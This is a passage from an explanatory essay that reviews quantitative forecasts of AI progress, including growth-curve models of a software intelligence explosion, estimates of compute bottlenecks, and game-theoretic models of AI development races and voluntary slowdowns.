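The earliest date comes from keeping only the small fraction of simulations that matched the new estimate. This is a legitimate way to update a model if its structure is right, but the forecasters suspected that it wasn't. The date also depends on what the simulations are required to match, and adding a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 to the requirements makes it later. The agreement between the other methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from one company and from employees' own impressions.

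All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. A superhuman AI researcher is a more demanding milestone than the superhuman coder that Lifland's first model predicted for August 2027, so the new forecast is not a return to the original one.

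Cotra (2026) moved in the same direction, calculating in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it will compound is uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent compounding, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could still appear.

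### Is the world ahead of *AI 2027* or behind it?

The AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's early predictions and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction and has since overtaken it. The gain in research speed from AI, which drives the rest of the scenario, was at only 17% of the prediction.

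After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues put the gain in research speed five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, quotes a similar estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the scenario reaches the current speed-up around March 2027. The change from 17% to five months ahead reflects both real acceleration and better measurement, because METR had data that earlier graders lacked. The earlier average of 65% hid how far the most important quantity was from the others. The new grade has the opposite weakness, since it depends on one uncertain estimate for one company.

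### Six weeks or three days?

By December 2026 people were using the AI 2027 timelines model to judge proposals for slowing AI down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

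Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Model. Amodei had also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop better ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this by running the project's model themselves.

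| Policy | Source | What it delays | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One six-week pause in pretraining | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
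| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Top-expert-dominating AI | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The pause has so little effect because Lifland assumes that all other research continues. Researchers keep improving their methods with the AI systems they already have, so they can presumably recover most of the lost time when pretraining resumes. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model and keeps the best AI out of the research. Lifland's longer waits begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. Even then, researchers keep using the previous model, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind.

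Lifland published these estimates three weeks after he and his colleagues had failed to explain their model's error. The estimates can still be useful, because the same error affects the runs with and without a pause, so a comparison between them can be roughly right even if both dates are wrong. This works only if the error is in a part of the model that the policy doesn't affect. If pretraining limits progress more than the model assumes, the estimate of two to three days is too low. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

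Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's two to three days also refer to different things. A six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that, besides postponing pretraining, Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving AI to making it safe, which would slow the research that continues in Lifland's simulation.

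## Why do growth models disagree about what AI will do?

In the AI 2027 timelines model, the time horizon becomes infinite because each doubling takes less time than the one before. Researchers had fitted curves with this property to human history long before anyone applied them to AI, and the most famous one gave a date in November 2026. The simplest version is

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+b)

Y is the size of a population or an economy, dY/dt is how fast it grows, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, a × Y^b. If b is 0, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If b is above 0, the growth rate rises as Y rises, and growth is hyperbolic. Every time Y doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^b, so the next doubling is that many times shorter. With b = 1, the doublings might take 100 years, then 50, then 25, and infinitely many of them fit into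 200 years. The exact solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ × (1 − b × g₀ × t)^(−1/b)

where Y₀ and g₀ are the size and growth rate at the start. Y becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(b × g₀). An economy growing at 3% a year would get there in 33 years if b is 1 and in 67 years if b is 0.5.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted this equation to 24 estimates of the world's population between the time of Christ and 1958. They reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with nature and grows faster. Their estimate of b was almost exactly 1, and the curve typically came within 7% of the data. It reached infinity in November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years. They jokingly gave the exact date as Friday, 13 November.

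The date lay only 4% beyond the period their data covered, measured in years, so they considered it fairly secure. But on their curve the population doubles about five times between the year 0 and 1958, and infinitely many times in the 69 years after that.

| Year | Population on the 1960 curve | Actual population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
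| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

For more than 30 years the forecast was, if anything, too low. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. On that date, the population was about 8.3 billion.

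Population growth fell from about 2% a year in the late 1960s to under 1% because parents chose to have fewer children as they became richer, not because people ran out of food. *End of the world in 2026?* instead attributes the model's failure to ignoring finite resources. The page also notes that a curve with its doomsday near 2100 fits the data reasonably well, so even a close match with two thousand years of history leaves the date uncertain by decades.

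The economist Michael Kremer explained in 1993 why the curve had fit the data for so long. Until about two centuries ago, most people lived near subsistence. A better way of growing wheat fed more people instead of making them richer, so the population rose in proportion to technology. More people had more ideas, so technology grew at a rate proportional to the population. Together, these effects make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is the equation above with b = 1. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. The regions that started with more land and people later had more advanced technology, as the theory implies.

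A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* notes that Kremer's simple model fits data going back a million years but eventually fails, because past some level of income people stop responding to economic progress by having more children. Kremer changed the model to allow for this. It was clear which part to change because the model, unlike von Foerster's curve, had a separate link between income and births.

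### World output since 10,000 BCE

A hyperbolic curve seems to fit output better than population, because output kept growing quickly after birth rates fell. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the accompanying paper, Roodman reports that, starting from output in 2019, the fitted model makes an explosion "essentially inevitable", with a median date of 2047.

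Roodman calls this implausible and doesn't offer it as a forecast. The model fits the steady growth of recent decades poorly, and when he lets the economy use up natural resources, an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concludes that over the long run the world economy tends towards instability rather than the steady growth that rich countries have come to expect.

The ancient data may not support even that much. Nobody recorded world output in 10,000 BCE, so economists estimate it by multiplying historians' guesses of the population by an income close to subsistence. Published estimates of the population at that date range from 1 million to 10 million. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who examined the argument in 2020, objected that figures this unreliable can't distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few long periods of steady growth, with jumps when people took up farming and when they built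 factories. A smooth curve suggests that acceleration is normal and will probably resume, whereas a history with only two jumps offers little basis for predicting when a third would happen.

The objection matters because the date of the explosion depends on b, and modellers can't get that value from recent data. World output has grown at a fairly steady or slightly falling rate since the 1960s, so a modeller who used only those decades would estimate b at about zero and predict no explosion.

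A better argument for acceleration doesn't need the ancient data. Tom Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, points out that in the most plausible theories of innovation, new ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth requires an ever-growing number of researchers. These theories are consistent with the lack of acceleration since 1880, but they predict acceleration if higher output once again produces more researchers. In Roodman's account, published by Open Philanthropy, that link broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can spend its revenue on chips and run more AI researchers on them. The argument then depends on whether this new link is strong enough, which ancient data can't establish.

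### Less than 1% in ten years

Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* considers growth of 20% to 30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. At 25% a year, the economy would become nine times as large in a decade. Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimates that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years.

His calculation uses Hulten's theorem: if a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly those tasks' share of the economy times the average saving. *AI Economics* (2026) splits this gain into four factors.

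| Factor | Acemoglu's value |
| --- | --- |
| Share of work, weighted by wages, that AI could affect | 19.9% |
| Share of that work worth handing to AI within ten years | 23% |
| Labour's share of the cost of the work | 53.5% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% |
| Product | 0.66% |

The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the 27% is an average from experiments with early language models in customer support and professional writing. Both may be out of date. The first two factors imply that AI affects only 4.6% of work by the mid-2030s, but in the forecasts that Todd checked, people were already doing 5.7% of work tasks with AI help by the end of 2025. Getting some help with a task is different from finding it profitable to automate, but the comparison suggests that the 23% is too low. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other numbers from the research literature into the same formula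 in 2024. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's.

Part of the disagreement is about parameters, and ordinary data on how people use AI will gradually settle that part. The rest is about the structure of the models. If AI could do every task in the economy and removed the entire cost of labour, the formula would give a gain of 53.5%, or about 4.4% a year for ten years, with no further gain after that. (Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it isn't reliable for a change this large.) No choice of inputs produces growth of 25% a year, because the formula contains no link from AI to new ideas.

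Acemoglu acknowledges this limit in his abstract, which says the formula holds as long as AI's effects come from cost savings and productivity improvements in individual tasks. The formula leaves out new products, new kinds of work and faster scientific discovery. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the most important channels, dismissing faster research in a single sentence. It estimates that even a modest change, such as more fields making progress with compute-heavy methods, could double productivity growth.

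The critic is right that the forecast leaves out science, but whether this matters depends on the period. A discovery made with AI in 2026 may take ten years to become a drug or a factory, so leaving science out of a forecast for 2034 is a defensible guess. The omission isn't defensible when someone cites the 0.66% as evidence that AI can't transform the economy at all, because the formula rules out such a transformation whatever numbers are entered.

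### The tasks that hold everything up

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model AI that can automate tasks in research as well as in production, so it can speed up the arrival of new ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat the paper as one of the founding works on the subject in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In the model, growth can become explosive if AI automates all of research, but if some necessary tasks still require people, those tasks may hold back everything else.

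Rapid progress in one area makes that area a smaller part of the economy, which economists call the Baumol effect. Farms produce far more per worker than they did two centuries ago, but further gains now add little to growth in rich countries, because food has become cheap and people spend most of their money on things that are harder to make more efficiently.

How much the slow tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Cars and steering wheels have an elasticity of zero, since a second steering wheel is useless without a second car. The scarce input caps output if σ is below 1, but if σ is above 1, output can grow without limit as the other input becomes more plentiful.

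*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the model to AI research and derives the ceiling. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and people do the rest, even unlimited AI labour can't multiply research by more than (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)). The table shows what this implies.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
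| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 130,000 times |

One person may say that the last 10% of tasks will keep research slow, and another that 90% automation is enough for an explosion. Both may be reasoning correctly from different values of σ. The value of 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), and Tadepalli notes that values like this are based on how easily capital replaces labour across whole economies. Nobody has measured how easily one research task replaces another inside an AI company.

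GATE connects the pieces that the other models treat separately. Spending on chips and better algorithms raises effective compute, which determines how many tasks AI can do. Automation raises output, and investors decide how much of that output to spend on more chips. Building quickly costs extra, which slows this feedback loop. GATE calculates the share of automated work, which grows with investment, whereas Acemoglu's 23% is an input. GATE also needs many more assumptions. Its results depend on so many guesses that Epoch AI was sensible to put the model online, where users can change them.

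### When AI improves its own software

The economy-wide loop takes time, because companies have to build chip factories and power plants. A faster loop might run through software alone. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. Modellers usually borrow an equation from Charles Jones's work on economic growth, which, leaving out a constant, is

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research effort. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β).

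This is von Foerster's equation again, with λ − β in place of b. The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. If r is above 1, software improvement accelerates towards infinity (an explosion), and if r is below 1, progress slows down (a fizzle).

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, after which the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and growth slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both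 cases, but only in the first do they get harder faster than the workforce grows.

With β = 1, each doubling is about 13% shorter than the last if r = 1.2, and about 15% longer if r = 0.8. These figures depend on λ and β separately, not only on r. Forethought ignores duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ to 1. With λ = 1, the same values of r make each doubling 11% shorter and 19% longer, respectively.

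Whether r exceeds 1 also matters less in the short run than the word "explosion" suggests. The table shows how much software improves in the first year of full automation, assuming β = 1.

| First doubling takes | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 3.7-fold | 4.5-fold |
| One month | 170-fold | Infinite after about eight months |

Forethought estimates that the current doubling time is six months, and guesses that it would be a month or two just after full automation. If automation brings no immediate jump in speed, an explosion and a fizzle look much the same for a year, but if the jump is large, even a fizzle would be dramatic. The size of the initial jump therefore matters at least as much as r to a policymaker worried about the first year.

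### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), partly by counting research papers to measure effort. Tadepalli compares their results with his own and with estimates by Forethought, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues, who used the history of chess programs.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
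| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several kinds of software | None given | 1–4 |

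Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include both outcomes. The estimates all use Jones's equation, so their rough agreement isn't evidence that the equation suits AI research. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply research effort by thousands. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation gives infinite progress immediately if there are infinitely many brilliant researchers, even though those researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

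The data are weak too. Counting only papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models depend on residual connections, a technique inspired by research on images. Measuring only the staff and chips of AI companies misses the work of universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so leaving it out overstates the growth of research effort and understates r.

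A reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* objected that half the inputs for one of its key estimates came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. The reader saw some value in crude estimates but worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The published range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, is wide enough to partly address this worry, but it covers only uncertainty about the inputs. Changing one structural assumption can move r further than that.

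### Is computing power the bottleneck?

Testing ideas in AI research takes a great deal of computing power, but some growth models assume that the research needs only researchers. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting to use them.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that whether a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible depends on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers' work.

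| Elasticity σ | Condition for an explosion |
| --- | --- |
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times labour's weight in research is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find over time |

The last condition is very demanding. If ideas got easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI. The middle condition is also demanding. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so labour has a weight of one third. That means dividing every estimate of r by three, which lowers even the 1.89 for language models to 0.63.

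Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If researchers and compute can easily replace each other, the companies should have used far more compute per employee as a result. They did, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1.

But the companies' AI models also grew enormously, so testing an idea at close to full size takes more compute each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version of the model, which uses the number of near-full-size experiments instead of the amount of raw compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers could not make up for a shortage of experiments, or the reverse. The same 27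 yearly observations thus imply either that compute is no obstacle or that it is a decisive one, depending on which version is used.

There are reasons to doubt both estimates. If the first version were right, adding the size of the AI models shouldn't have changed its estimate, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They also say all their checks gave similar results, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate dropped to 0.89, on the other side of the line. The second version needs data on how much compute companies use for research, which hardly any of them reveal, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training. The number of full-size experiments a company can run is the ratio of those two quantities, so they in effect assumed that this number never changed. They warn that this could make the result badly wrong.

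The one-third figure, which comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, is also in dispute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went into final training runs, and 90% into experiments and other work that never reached a public product. That would make research compute nine times training compute rather than a third of it. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't change σ, but if nobody knows the ratio for one company in one year, we can't say that it stayed constant for ten years.

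### Two estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing σ by asking how much a better AI model speeds up research today. In their growth model, progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product of three numbers is greater than 1: the return to research (which plays the role of r), how much AI capability rises when algorithms improve, and how much research effort rises when capability does.

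They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The estimated return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Scaling data suggest that capability rises by about 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

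To see how close the companies are to a self-sustaining loop, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive. Even if that were true, and AI had given them no help at the start of that period, their productivity would have risen by only 9% per point. A rise of 15% per point would have required them to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

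That conclusion depends on the tripling of algorithmic efficiency, which is one of several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues survey. Another estimate, which includes every stage of development, is a tenfold improvement a year. If that is right and the other inputs are unchanged, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold only about 7% per point, which the companies would already have passed. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and if research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold rises.

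METR later found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but the company's staff and computing power were growing too. A self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without growth in either, and the finding doesn't show whether this one would.

Tadepalli questions the other models' assumption that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. If that were true, enough first-year students could do better AI research than the leader of the original GPT project. He therefore separates efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can run, from capability, which determines how many kinds of task they can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the company spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

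To measure capability, he combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's tasks. On his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take on 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, far above the required 1, while the return on efficiency is only 1.07. When he drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, 49% of the draws put both returns above 1.

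Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. One reason is that his model leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments, so it doesn't address the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure. His estimate of research inputs also counts only staff. If it included compute, at the growth rates and weights Ho and Whitfill use, the 1.07 would fall to about 0.8. Another reason is that METR chose its tasks because it could time people doing them and score the results, so the tasks may not represent an AI company's work.

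His sensitivity analysis is more useful than the 49%. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The elasticity between tasks has a large effect on the ceiling but accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty about an explosion, because the return on capability is usually high enough for one whatever the elasticity is.

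### What could settle the disagreement

The equations show that people who expect a gain of 0.66% and people who expect an explosion disagree mainly about whether AI will speed up the discovery of ideas, whether the remaining human tasks will hold it back, and whether researchers can make progress without more chips. How useful AI is in an office is a smaller part of the disagreement. A verbal argument can raise all of these doubts, but Whitfill and Wu's conditions show that the need for more chips could by itself prevent a software explosion, even if r is well above 1.

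Further analysis of 27 yearly observations won't resolve the disagreement. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They would also test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, researchers can rely on small experiments, and compute is less of a bottleneck. But a test at the largest scale costs as much as training a leading AI model, so only a few companies could run it. One commenter suggested instead studying what makes particular research tasks hard to automate, such as AI's difficulty in learning from few examples.

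Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute for the experiment with budgets. Companies could ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be subjective, but if managers expected almost no gain from doubling the staff alone, that would be a strong hint about σ.

Efficiency progress should be the easiest to measure, because companies know how much compute it takes to train and run each of their models. They have published little of this data since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of their research budgets AI companies spend on running AI models. OpenAI said that the share of research compute going to AI coding grew 100-fold but didn't give the starting share, so outsiders can infer only that it was no more than 1%.

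## What do models of AI races and of risky growth establish?

In most growth models, the speed of AI research follows from inputs such as chips and researchers. Race models add rivals, so each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. Most people in the debate already believe that competition makes developers careless, so a model that shows only this adds little. Race models are more useful if they show how strong the effect is, when it disappears and which remedies could backfire.

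### Two teams and one prize

The best-known race model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level s. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

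A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. When e, the level of enmity, is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the stronger team chooses complete safety, it scores 0.5, and the weaker one can win with a safety level just under 0.6. To prevent this, the stronger team has to lower its safety to 0.4, the size of its lead. The weaker team then couldn't win even with no precautions, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, because the rival now minds losing to a careful winner less. In general, the leader's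 safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The table shows the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from the formulas in the report.

| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
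| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The payoffs almost directly imply that lower enmity between teams never increases the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, but not when each team knows only its own capability and capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with five teams the most capable one is rarely weak.

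Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing, even about themselves, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. The report's abstract contains the stronger claim that the danger increases the more teams know. The last row of the table is a counterexample, and such cases are acknowledged in the main text.

The information result assumes that a tiny advantage in score decides the race, that teams choose only once, and that they can't make agreements. The safest column also assumes that teams don't know how good they are. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That assumption poorly describes companies that now compare their models on public benchmarks.

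### What if rivals can wait?

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can put off using a dangerous technology until they understand it better. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up in each period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At level 3 the danger is gone. The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster.

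Making the technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time someone deploys it, both states can hold back and use a weaker version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both always deploy the strongest version they have. Reducing the risk per deployment from 21% to 16% may therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, though further improvements would lower it again. These figures are for the least dangerous equilibrium, and they depend on governments knowing the risk and responding to it. Governments that deploy whatever they have regardless of the risk would benefit from every safety improvement.

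A close race can also be safer than an uneven one. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a tie is the most dangerous case when all capabilities are public, because neither team has a lead it can give up for safety. With capabilities public, the weaker team always loses, so its recklessness harms nobody. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard can deploy a system it barely understands, and either win with it or cause a disaster. If enmity is high and the laggard's inferior system has a reasonable chance of winning, the danger falls when the laggard catches up, because it can then build an equally powerful system more safely. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to win, it waits, and the uneven race is safer. Export controls that hold a rival back could therefore reduce the danger or increase it, depending on how far behind the rival ends up and how much it fears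 losing.

### When would companies slow down by themselves?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", or slow AI development so that safety research can keep up. The same month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government making them. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, and safety advances at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, a disaster may occur that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

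Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20%, a rival's year at full speed lowers them by 10%, and safety advances at half speed. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the firms are ahead of safety. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, each gives up half of its 10% net growth, or 5% a year. A firm that slows down alone gives up half of 20%, or 10% a year. These are the model's two cutoffs for the yearly risk of disaster. Below 5%, the firms race. Between 5% and 10%, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable, and above 10% only keeping pace is.

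If racing carries a 4% risk of disaster each year, the firms would still race, even though that adds up to about a one in three chance of disaster within a decade. They count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about wider losses would find it easier to slow down. Finding out what AI companies care about requires evidence from outside the model.

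Here, information about rivals helps sustain the agreement. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, a firm that breaks the agreement can build up a lead before its rival responds. With the same numbers, a yearly risk of 6% and a discount rate of 12%, the agreement holds as long as this delay is no more than about three years. If the risk is barely above 5%, even a short delay is too long. In the one-shot race, a team that knows its rival's capability can work out how much safety it has to sacrifice, whereas firms that can keep adjusting their speed can use the same knowledge to punish a rival that speeds up. So anyone who cites a race model for or against transparency has to argue that the real contest has the same timing as the model.

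### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Much of the debate about whether rivals can agree to slow down draws on two simple games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, racing is the better choice only if the other side races. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the others will help.

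The same contest can be either game. In the table, which uses invented payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side. If either side races, there may be a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. If there is no disaster, racing alone is worth 6, holding back while the other side races is worth 1, and racing together is worth 3 to each side.

| What happens | Your payoff if a race has a 10% risk of disaster | Your payoff if it has a 50% risk |
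| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither races | 4 | 4 |
| Only you race | 5.4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Only your rival races | 0.9 | 0.5 |

At a 10% risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, since racing yields 5.4 rather than 4 if your rival holds back, and 2.7 rather than 0.9 if your rival races. At a 50% risk, it is a stag hunt, and holding back is better if you are more than 50% sure that your rival will too. The game changes from one to the other at a risk of one third. Just above that point, holding back is better only if you are very confident that your rival will do the same. At a 40% risk, you would have to be more than 75% sure.

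The choice of game affects which policies make sense. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need an enforceable agreement, or repeated dealings in which they can punish cheating. In a stag hunt, they only need good reason to believe each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and rejects that case, arguing that advocates underrate the dangers of racing and may overrate the gains. It adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. These are mostly factual claims about the payoffs, though how bad it would be for a rival to win is partly a value judgment, so writing out a payoff table doesn't settle the dispute.

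In the pacing model, firms face something like a stag hunt when the risk is in the middle range, because both would rather pace than race, but either outcome is stable. If they can hide their progress for too long, the contest becomes more like a prisoner's dilemma, because they still prefer pacing but can't sustain it.

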